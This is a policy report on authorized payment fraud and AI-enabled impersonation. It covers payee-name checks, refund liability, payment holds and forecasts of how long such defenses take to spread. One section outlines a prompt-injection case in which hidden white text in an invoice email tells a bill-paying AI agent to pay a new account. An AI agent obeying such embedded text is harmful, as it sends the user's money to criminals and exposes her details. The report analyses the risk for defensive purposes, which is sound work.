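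Authorized payment fraud is harder for a bank to prevent than account break-ins. When a thief breaks into an account, the bank may see a new phone in an unusual place. A deceived customer, as Bera points out, uses her own device and answers every security question correctly. Most of the deception also takes place outside the bank. UK Finance traced about 70% of British authorized fraud cases in 2024 to online sources such as social media and fake websites. Making only banks pay gives a social media company no reason to remove a fake investment advertisement. A bank can still warn the customer, delay the payment or refuse it, and the receiving bank can check who opens its accounts.

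### Checking the payee's name

For decades, bank transfers ignored the recipient's name and went wherever the account number pointed. A criminal could therefore send an invoice in a builder's name with their own account number on it. Payee-name checks close this gap:

1. The customer types in the builder's name and the account number.
2. Her bank sends both to the bank that holds the account.
3. That bank compares the name with its records and replies within seconds that it matches, nearly matches or doesn't match.
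4. Her bank shows her the answer, and she decides whether to pay.

The check works only if both banks take part. Britain's payments regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it in 2020. Those groups handled most transfers, so coverage was high from the start. Criminals then moved their receiving accounts toward firms that did not yet offer the check, and the regulator ordered about 400 more firms to adopt it by October 2024. Banks in the euro area have had to offer the check free of charge since October 9, 2025.

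It is hard to measure how much fraud the checks prevented. SurePay, which built a similar Dutch system in 2017, reported 81% less invoice fraud, but it sells the service. British losses rose in 2021, the first full year of the checks. A criminal on the phone can explain a mismatch in advance ("the account is in our lawyer's name") or use an account whose name matches the story. The checks are strongest against false invoices, because nobody is on the phone to explain the warning away.

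### Britain's refunds

In 2019 several British banks agreed to a voluntary code for refunding blameless victims of authorized fraud. Banks applied it so differently that in 2022 some refunded over 90% of their customers' losses and others around 10%. Refunds became mandatory on October 7, 2024, for transfers within Britain by consumers, very small businesses and small charities. Victims should get back up to £85,000 within five business days, unless they took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

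The split is the most useful part of the design because a criminal needs an account to receive the money, and the firm that provides it can check new customers and watch for accounts that empty as soon as money arrives. Before the split, that firm usually paid little or nothing.

Victims clearly did better. In the first nine months, firms returned 88% of the money lost in cases that the rules covered, about £112 million, according to the regulator. Losses did not fall:

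| Year | Authorized fraud losses in Britain | Change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £583 million | First full year of name checks at the largest banks |
| 2022 | £485 million | |
| 2023 | £460 million | Name checks extended to more firms |
| 2024 | £450 million | Refunds mandatory from October |
| 2025 | About £570 million | First full year of mandatory refunds |

These are UK Finance's figures. The 2025 total is calculated from the losses that began with calls and texts, which Ofcom quotes as £160 million, or 28% of the total. If the 2025 total counts the same things as the earlier figures, losses rose by about a quarter.

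That doesn't show that refunds caused the increase. A few investment scams can add large sums to the total, and criminals' methods improved everywhere. Refunds may also bring more victims forward. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) describes an American survey in which 75% gave doubt about getting their money back as a reason for not reporting a scam. The receiving firms have also had little time to change how they open accounts. Still, liability alone did not bring losses down within a year.

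### The rest of the world

Other governments have made banks liable for less, or have shared the duty more widely:

| Place | Rule | Who pays when a deceived customer sends the money | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Payment regulation, agreed in November 2025 | The bank, if the criminal posed as that bank | Does not apply yet |
| Australia | Scams Prevention Framework Act, February 2025 | A bank, phone company or online platform that failed in its duties, otherwise the customer | Too early to tell |
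| Singapore | Shared Responsibility Framework, December 2024 | The customer | Total scam losses fell 17.9% in the first half of 2026, probably for other reasons |

The European agreement also covers online platforms. If a platform knows about fraudulent content and leaves it up, it must repay the bank that refunded the victim. To qualify for a refund, a customer must report the fraud to the police and the bank.

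Australia's law requires companies to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of up to about A$50 million, but it doesn't guarantee victims a refund. Its duties apply to an industry only after the government designates that industry. Australians' reported losses fell by about 26% in 2024, to A$2 billion, before the law passed. Earlier cooperation between banks, phone companies and a new national anti-scam center may explain part of the drop.

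Singapore's framework covers phishing in which the criminal steals login details and makes the payment. The bank pays the whole loss if it failed in a listed duty, such as imposing a 12-hour wait before a newly activated security token can make risky transactions. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block forged sender names, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer pays. Each company therefore knows exactly what it must do to avoid paying, which makes the rules easier to enforce than a general duty of care. But companies have no reason to do more than the list requires. The framework can't explain much of the fall in Singapore's losses, because most scam losses there come from payments that victims make themselves, which it doesn't cover.

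### Slowing payments down

A delay gives customers time to reconsider and banks time to call them. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Singapore's large banks went further in October 2025. If an account has at least S$50,000 and more than half of it would leave within a day, they hold or reject the transfers for 24 hours.

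Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise*, propose something similar for American banks. They argue that some frauds with faked executives now run from first contact to payment in 10 to 30 minutes, so delaying suspicious payments matters more than predicting fraud perfectly. Under their plan, a bank's software would mark a payment yellow or red if it was unusually large, went to a new or risky recipient, or came during a burst of transfers. Staff would then call the requester on a number already on file and record the result before releasing the money. Payments over $500,000 would always need such a call, and a second person would have to approve any change to the recipient's details.

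They estimate that the call adds about three minutes to a suspicious payment, and that the full checks could stretch a legitimate large payment from a few minutes to 15 or 20. Fraud teams' costs would rise by 10% to 15% in the first six to twelve months. In their invented example, a regional bank gets 800 alerts a day, 90% of them false, so it delays nine honest payments for every fraudulent one. Reviewing the alerts at 15 minutes each would take 200 staff hours a day. An AI assistant that halved the number needing review and cut each review to nine minutes would reduce this to 60 hours.

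The main evidence offered that payment delays work is Britain's record in 2024, when authorized fraud cases fell by 20% and losses by 2%. This evidence is weak because many things changed at once and losses later rose. Bera lists how to measure the effect of warnings and payment holds as an open question. Delays probably work best against a forged order from the boss, which one phone call exposes. They should help much less in a romance or investment scam, where the victim has trusted the criminal for months and will confirm the payment when the bank calls.

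### Objections to making banks pay

Banks warn that customers will take less care if someone else covers their losses. Herley's reasoning supports them, since he thought users were rational to ignore advice that mainly saved the bank money. But American banks have long had to refund unauthorized payments even to negligent customers, and electronic payments remained a good business. In the first three months of Britain's rules, firms rejected only about 2% of claims because the customer had been careless. Britain also lets firms deduct up to £100 from a refund. Fear of blame can keep people from reporting losses, and a bank can't freeze money that nobody reports missing. Bera found that 14% of people who reported a loss to an institution felt blamed for it. The share was 23% in households with incomes below $50,000 and 7% in those above $100,000.

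A more serious objection is that holds also delay honest customers. A home buyer can miss a deadline while a bank reviews the payment. Limiting holds to large transfers and new recipients, as Singapore and the Philadelphia proposal largely do, reduces these delays.

Refunds can also ruin a small payment company. Britain's regulator first planned a limit of £415,000 per claim, split between two firms, so one large fraud could have cost a firm £207,500. Shortly before the rules began, it cut the limit to £85,000, so a firm owes at most £42,500 per claim. The regulator calculated that this would still cover more than 99% of claims and about 90% of the money. Victims of the largest frauds, often people who lost their life savings, bear the losses above the limit.

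Criminals can avoid these rules by moving the money through cryptocurrency. A British victim who transfers savings to a crypto account in her own name has not yet paid the criminal, so the refund rules don't cover the transfer, and they don't apply when she sends the coins on. Some banks have responded by restricting payments to crypto accounts. Chase's British bank stopped customers from making them in October 2023, which also shut out people who just wanted to buy cryptocurrency. In the United States, cryptocurrency investment fraud was already the largest source of reported losses in 2025, even without a refund rule to push criminals toward it.

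## How long will defenses against AI impersonation take?

Scam warnings that a phone or app maker can add alone will probably reach half of American smartphones between 2028 and 2033. American phone companies already sign half of all calls, but they probably can't start refusing unsigned ones before 2032. Signed photos and videos need support from cameras, apps and websites, and will probably take until 2036 or later. These dates are based on how long earlier defenses took, and past cases show that such estimates can be wrong by five years or more.

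### The lags in one table

The table shows how many years each defense took to reach half coverage, starting from its common standard, or from its first working version if it needed no standard. Some defenses spread only after a government or a dominant company required them. For these, the table shows the years before and after the mandate separately.

| Defense | Class | Count starts | Wait for a mandate | Mandate to half coverage | Total years |
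|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical spam filters | One-sided | 2002 | | | About 3 |
| Spam filtering of any kind, from the first blocklist | One-sided | 1997 | | | About 8 |
| Google's second login step | One-sided | 2011 | | | Over 7 |
| SPF on popular domains | Voluntary two-sided | 2006 | | | 14 |
| Security keys and passkeys | Voluntary two-sided | 2014 | | | Over 10 |
| DMARC enforcement on popular domains | Voluntary two-sided | 2015 | | | Over 11 |
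| Sender names on texts in Singapore | Mandated | 2022 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Payee-name checks in Britain | Mandated | 2017 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DMARC at US federal agencies | Mandated | 2015 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Blocking foreign calls that show British landline numbers | Mandated | 2021 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| US call signing | Mandated | 2018 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| US chip cards | Mandated | Mid-1990s | 20 | About 3 | About 23 |

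The count for payee-name checks starts with the Dutch system, which predates Britain's. The chip-card mandate is the card networks' 2015 liability rule, and the figure of three years after it is approximate.

Defenses that a provider could deploy alone spread quickly when the provider turned them on for everyone. Google's two-step verification also needed no other company's help, but users had to opt in, and fewer than 10% of accounts had it after seven years.

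SPF is the only voluntary two-sided defense in the table that has reached half coverage. It took 14 years, and the others may take longer.

The six mandated defenses took between 1 and 23 years, and the middle four took 3 to 8. Mandates worked fastest where one authority could give orders to a few organizations. But these six include only defenses that were eventually mandated. DMARC enforcement on ordinary domains still has no mandate after eleven years, so the typical wait is longer than these cases suggest.

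Spam filters and the British landline rule reached half coverage and enforced coverage at the same time. The US agencies reached enforced coverage about a year after half coverage. Britain's name checks took another four years to cover most of the remaining firms. SPF still lacks enforced coverage about six years after reaching half of popular domains.

### Where today's defenses stand

Criminals began using AI impersonation on a large scale around 2024, the year of the fake Biden calls and the Arup fraud. That date may be too early for video, since Hong Kong's police had counted only three deepfake fraud cases by the end of May 2024.

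| Channel | Defense | Class | First working version | Common standard | Coverage now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Warnings based on a whole conversation | One-sided | March 2025 | Not needed | One texting app |
| Text | DMARC enforcement | Voluntary two-sided | 2007 | 2015 | 21.5% of popular domains |
| Voice | Call signing | Mandated | 2019 | 2018 | 54.8% of US calls |
| Voice | Scam warnings during calls | One-sided | November 2024 | Not needed | Some phone models |
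| Video and photos | Content provenance | Voluntary two-sided | By 2025 | 2022 | A few phone models |
| Live video | Deepfake detection | One-sided | None reliable yet | Not needed | Unknown |
| All three | Payee-name checks on US transfers | Awaiting a mandate | 2017, in the Netherlands | None in the US | No US rule |

The last row is there because most of these frauds end in a payment, whichever channel the criminal used.

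### From lags to dates

Each estimate adds the lag for its class to the defense's starting date, or extends the trend if the defense is already spreading.

- **Conversation warnings:** March 2025 plus 3 to 8 years gives 2028 to 2033.
- **Call warnings:** November 2024 plus 3 to 8 years gives late 2027 to late 2032. Owners must turn the feature on and have a suitable phone, so 2029 to 2034 is more realistic.
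- **DMARC enforcement:** The share of popular domains rose from 1.0% in October 2017 to 21.5% in July 2026, or 2.3 points a year. At that rate it reaches half in 2038. If a large mailbox provider required enforcement in 2028, half coverage could come around 2031, since the share of domains publishing a DMARC record doubled within three years of Google's last announcement.
- **Call signing:** Refusing unsigned calls makes sense only when few real calls are unsigned. If every robocall were unsigned, and blocking a real call were as bad as letting a robocall through, about 94% of calls would have to be signed. The signed share has risen by about 6.8 points a year since early 2022, which gives 2032. Some robocalls are signed, so the real threshold is higher.
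- **Provenance:** The C2PA standard dates from 2022, and 14 more years gives 2036.

Only 46.9% of the domains that publish a DMARC record enforce it. If that share stayed the same, fewer than half of popular domains would enforce DMARC even if all of them published a record.

Most of these dates each depend on one decision by a company or regulator. The next table gives the chance of each decision by the end of 2030, and the chance that the defense succeeds by the end of 2035 with and without that decision. For DMARC, the combined chance is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 41%. The probabilities are judgments based on the record.

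| Outcome by the end of 2035 | Decision that would speed it up | Chance of the decision | Success with it | Success without it | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of smartphones have conversation warnings | Apple and Google turn them on by default | 60% | 95% | 65% | 83% |
| Half of smartphones have call warnings | Apple and Google turn them on by default | 50% | 95% | 60% | 78% |
| Half of popular domains enforce DMARC | Google or Microsoft requires it | 40% | 80% | 15% | 41% |
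| US carriers refuse unsigned calls | The FCC ends the exemption for old lines | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Half of US transfers get a name check | A federal order | 35% | 90% | 10% | 38% |
| Half of the photos and video people see carry a signed record | Apple and Google accept one format and large sites keep the records | 30% | 55% | 5% | 20% |

The forecast by channel is then:

| Defense | Half coverage | Enforced coverage | Chance of enforced coverage by the end of 2035 |
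|---|---|---|---|
| Text: conversation warnings | 2028–2033 | 2028–2037, if apps move flagged messages to a junk folder | 50% |
| Text: DMARC | 2031–2038 | 2031–2042 | 25% |
| Voice: call signing | Reached in July 2026 | 2032–2038 | 40% |
| Voice: call warnings | 2029–2034 | Unlikely, since the phone would have to cut off the call | 10% |
| Video and photos: provenance | 2036 or later | 2042 or later | 5% |
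| Payments: US name checks | Up to 3 years after an order | About 4 years after that | 20% |

This report gives no date for when defenses against impersonation will mature for live video calls between private individuals. C2PA extended its standard to live streaming in December 2025, and adding the 14 years SPF took to mature gives 2039. But an ordinary video call would also need a way to prove who is holding the phone.

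### What holds up each channel

**Old phone equipment** is the main obstacle for voice. The other exemptions from call signing matter little. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) reports that only 105 companies, about 1% of those in the agency's database, claimed they couldn't get the credential needed for signing. But Congress wrote the exemption for older lines into the TRACED Act, and the FCC's yearly review of hardship exemptions doesn't cover it. A 2025 FCC proposal, described in the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, would give companies two years to replace those lines or authenticate calls another way. If the FCC adopted it in 2027, the deadline would fall in 2029. Until then, the share of signed calls could drop again, as it did in 2025.

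**Missing provenance signatures** hold up photos and recorded video, because an unsigned file may still be genuine.

**Cross-border carriers and payments** limit every national mandate. A foreign phone company has no duty to sign its calls, and a stolen transfer may leave the country within hours. A regulator can still cut companies off from its own country's phone network. In November 2026 the FCC banned eight phone companies that had ignored requests to trace illegal calls, and gave other carriers two days to stop accepting their traffic (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026). Six days later it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026). Such bans are much quicker than replacing equipment, but a banned company's customers can move to another carrier.

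**Liability** is the obstacle for payments, because American law still gives receiving banks little reason to check names.

**Proof of identity between private individuals** is the hardest problem, because no company or regulator stands between a parent and a caller who sounds like their child. The FCC has proposed that when carriers give a call level A, they send the caller's verified identity to the recipient's phone. It has also asked for comment on stricter identity checks for phone customers, which would require carriers to collect at least a name, a physical address, a government ID number and another phone number (FCC). Techdirt's *shaken/stir* reports that 16 groups objected in August 2026 that the plan would undermine privacy. Their objection is serious, since some people, such as those hiding from an abusive partner, need a phone that nobody can trace to them. Even with the rule,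 the recipient's phone would identify the subscriber, not the person speaking.

### Two earlier forecasts

In January 2004, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Microsoft's chairman Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. He was partly right about inboxes, because filters became dependable around then, but spam's share of email kept growing until about 2008. Gates had put much of his hope in schemes that made senders solve a puzzle or risk a payment, which were never widely adopted.

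A forecaster in 2004 would have done better by sorting the defenses into classes. Two years was a reasonable forecast for filters, which were one-sided and already working. Puzzles, payments and sender checks were two-sided, and their closest precedent, the chip card, was still rare in American shops about a decade after its standard. The forecaster could have predicted "ten years or more" for sender checks, and SPF, one such check, reached half of popular domains about 16 years later. This is an easy test, though, because the classes come from a record that already includes the outcome.

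A stricter test is to leave out one mandated defense at a time and predict its lag from the median of the other five. The prediction is within a year for British name checks, British landline blocking and the US agencies. It is three years too long for Singapore's sender names, five years too short for US call signing and 20 years too short for chip cards. The method works about half the time, and its largest errors underestimate the lag.

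In a second, more recent forecast, the consulting firm Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its staff scored each of the 26 crime types in the FBI's data for AI risk, then assumed growth rates for conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Losses in the conservative scenario were about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud*.

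The headline of that article treats the $40 billion as AI fraud alone, and many others have done the same. *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime*, a page by DuckDuckGoose, which sells deepfake detection, describes the $12.3 billion for 2023 as "deepfake-enabled financial crime". The FBI's total for all internet crime that year was $12.5 billion, so if the page were right, almost all the money lost would have involved deepfakes. Deloitte invited the mistake by writing that generative AI's threat "could cost banks and their customers" $40 billion.

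Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year implies losses of about $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion, so total losses are slightly below the forecast. They would have to grow 38% a year to reach $40 billion by 2027. If they keep growing at 2025's rate of 26%, they will be about $33 billion in 2027.

This doesn't confirm that AI drove the increase. Complaints that mentioned AI made up only $893 million of the 2025 total, though victims miss many uses of AI. Investment fraud accounted for about half of the growth since 2023. Recorded losses had grown by about 44% a year between 2020 and 2023, mostly before criminals had good chatbots, so Deloitte was forecasting slower growth. Its estimate that losses from AI-enabled email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 under aggressive adoption looks much less accurate. Losses from all business email compromise were $3.05 billion in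 2025, up 10% in a year, and would have to almost double in each of the next two years to reach that figure.

### Will the email record transfer?

Defenses could spread faster this time because a few companies control the software. Apple and Google make the operating systems of nearly all smartphones, while SPF had to spread among hundreds of thousands of domain owners. Passkeys, which have this advantage, had reached 26% of sign-ins at nine large companies about three and a half years after Apple, Google and Microsoft backed them. If that growth continued, passkeys would pass half of sign-ins at those companies in late 2028.

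The standards for call signing, DMARC and provenance already exist, so these defenses can skip the eleven years that email went without an SPF specification.

Programmers can also use AI to write detection software, and mail providers can use it to read suspicious messages. But AI mostly shortens the engineering, and the longest delays in the historical record came after the engineering was done. For example, AI can write new software for an old phone exchange, but the exchange's owner still has to decide to pay for new lines.

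Other differences point toward longer delays. Spammers took years to change their tricks, whereas the seven video generators in Shykula and colleagues' test all came out within nine months. Existing detectors did much worse on them than on older fakes. A defense that depends on spotting fakes may reach half coverage and stop working in the same year. Defenses that check a number, a domain or an account don't have this problem, but most of them are the slow, two-sided kind.

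The spam and phishing record is probably a good guide to how long two-sided defenses will take, but it probably somewhat overstates the time needed for warnings that phone makers can add alone. The forecast therefore puts the chance of half coverage by 2035 at about 80% for warnings and only 20% for provenance.

### When the victim is an AI agent

Designers of email defenses assumed that the person reading the message was the one who might be fooled. An AI agent is a program that reads, replies and pays on its user's behalf, so a criminal can deceive the agent without the user seeing anything.

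Suppose a builder's customer lets an agent handle her bills. A criminal emails an invoice from a lookalike domain, with a line in white text on a white background saying that the builder has changed banks and that the owner has approved the change. The email would pass DMARC because the criminal controls the lookalike domain. The customer wouldn't see the hidden line, but the agent would read it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the email's contents as the same kind of text, and it can't reliably tell which words have authority. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

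The agent may also give a criminal information, such as when the customer will be traveling or which builder she uses. It may answer within seconds, and the criminal can ask a million agents as easily as one.

Fooling agents also differs from fooling people because copies of an agent behave alike. Most employees who receive a phishing email don't click, and some report it. But if a trick works on an agent that a million customers use, a criminal can repeat it on all of them before anyone notices. One software update can then protect them all, which no training course has done for people.

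Agents can also be safer than people in some ways. An agent doesn't panic when a caller says a relative is in danger. Its maker can program it to compare every new account number with past invoices and to ask the owner before it pays anyone new. These checks are a one-sided defense that the maker could turn on by default, so they could spread within a few years. However, customers buy agents to avoid being asked, and a maker whose agent asks too often may lose them to a rival.

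American liability rules fit AI agents poorly because they depend on who ordered the payment. A customer who lets an agent pay her bills has authorized the agent, but not a payment it makes to a criminal. Citibank's new terms on responsibility for AI agents suggest that banks expect a dispute. A standard way for agents to prove whom they act for would help shops and banks, but it would work only if both the agents and the businesses they deal with adopted it. If it spread at the same rate as SPF, a standard published in 2027 would reach half coverage in 2041.

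### Theories of adaptation

Several writers on AI policy argue that society should prepare for dangerous AI capabilities because it can't keep them from spreading. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". The most advanced models are expensive to train, but the cost of matching their abilities falls quickly. Once the first model with a dangerous ability appears, defenders know what is coming and can prepare before such models become widely available.

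Fraud gives two rough measurements of such buffers:

| Ability | First evidence | Cheap and widely available | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning a particular person's voice | 2019, the British energy company | By 2024, for about $5 a month | About 5 years |
| Writing personalized phishing | 2023, GPT-4 | By 2026, small models on private hardware | About 3 years |

Statistical spam filters and several of the mandated defenses could have spread within three years, but SPF could not have spread within either buffer. Toner's idea therefore works best for defenses that one party can deploy or one regulator can order, which is a reason to start two-sided defenses long before anyone needs them. Against voice cloning, the United States used the buffer for call signing, which can't detect a clone.

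Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. For persuasive text and cloned voices, the buffer has already ended. Gressel and colleagues found no scams that AI runs from start to finish, so the buffer may still exist for those, though falling AI prices may soon end it.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what to do with the time. Society can make harmful use harder (avoid), stop it from succeeding (defend) or limit the damage afterward (remedy). For fraud, closing scammers' accounts is an example of avoidance, call-backs are a defense, and freezing a stolen transfer is a remedy. They also describe a cycle with three steps:

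1. Identify and assess the risks.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Carry out the responses and measure whether they work.

They give three reasons why known responses go unused: people don't share an understanding of the problem, institutions lack the capacity to act together, and countries don't coordinate. All three hindered email authentication, but institutions' inability to act together hindered it most, as the critical-mass problem shows.

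Their framework is a good checklist, but it doesn't estimate how long each step takes. The record suggests the third step takes longest. For example, nobody has counted how many companies follow the FBI's 2015 advice to call back before paying. Their example shows why measurement matters. They suggest anti-phishing training against targeted phishing, but the hospital trial later found that it made little difference.

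In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model's refusals will always be a weak defense, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or phishing. They say the main protection has to come later, from email filters, browser warnings and secure operating systems. They call this approach resilience and prefer it to restricting who can have powerful models. For phishing, such restrictions would come too late, since small models can already write the emails.

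Their argument is weakest on how long defenses take. They note that defenses against phishing "have evolved over decades to become effective", but reported losses from business email compromise rose for much of that time. Many people can be left unprotected while a defense is becoming effective.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that attackers don't have to wait for slow organizations to adopt AI, and that openly available models trail the best ones by only a few months. They also explain that governments have invested too little in resilience because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, whereas one order can restrict an AI company. Much of resilience is therefore itself a two-sided defense, and those who must act have the same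 reasons to wait. The writer Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify stronger government action. For fraud, the better use of government power is probably to require defenses that already exist, as Singapore did within about a year.

### What would change the forecast

Besides the decisions in the table of probabilities, several observations should move the dates:

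| Observation | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|
| The share of signed calls stays above 60% through 2027 | Refusal of unsigned calls could come before 2032 |
| It falls below 45% again | Add at least two years |
| Apple's phones start to display C2PA records, or Google's start to display Apple's | Provenance could reach half coverage in the early 2030s |
| British authorized fraud losses fall in both 2026 and 2027 | Raise the chance that other countries make banks pay, and that banks check names |
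| Police find a scam center where AI holds most conversations through to the payment | Losses will probably rise before most defenses reach half coverage |
| Criminals steal from thousands of users of one AI agent | Expect rapid one-sided fixes, and a dispute over who pays |

The most useful missing evidence is on whether warnings reduce losses, since warnings are likely to arrive first. Google or Apple could turn them on for a random half of users in one country and compare how much money each half loses. If the warnings made little difference, the earliest dates in the forecast would be a poor guide to when people will be safer.
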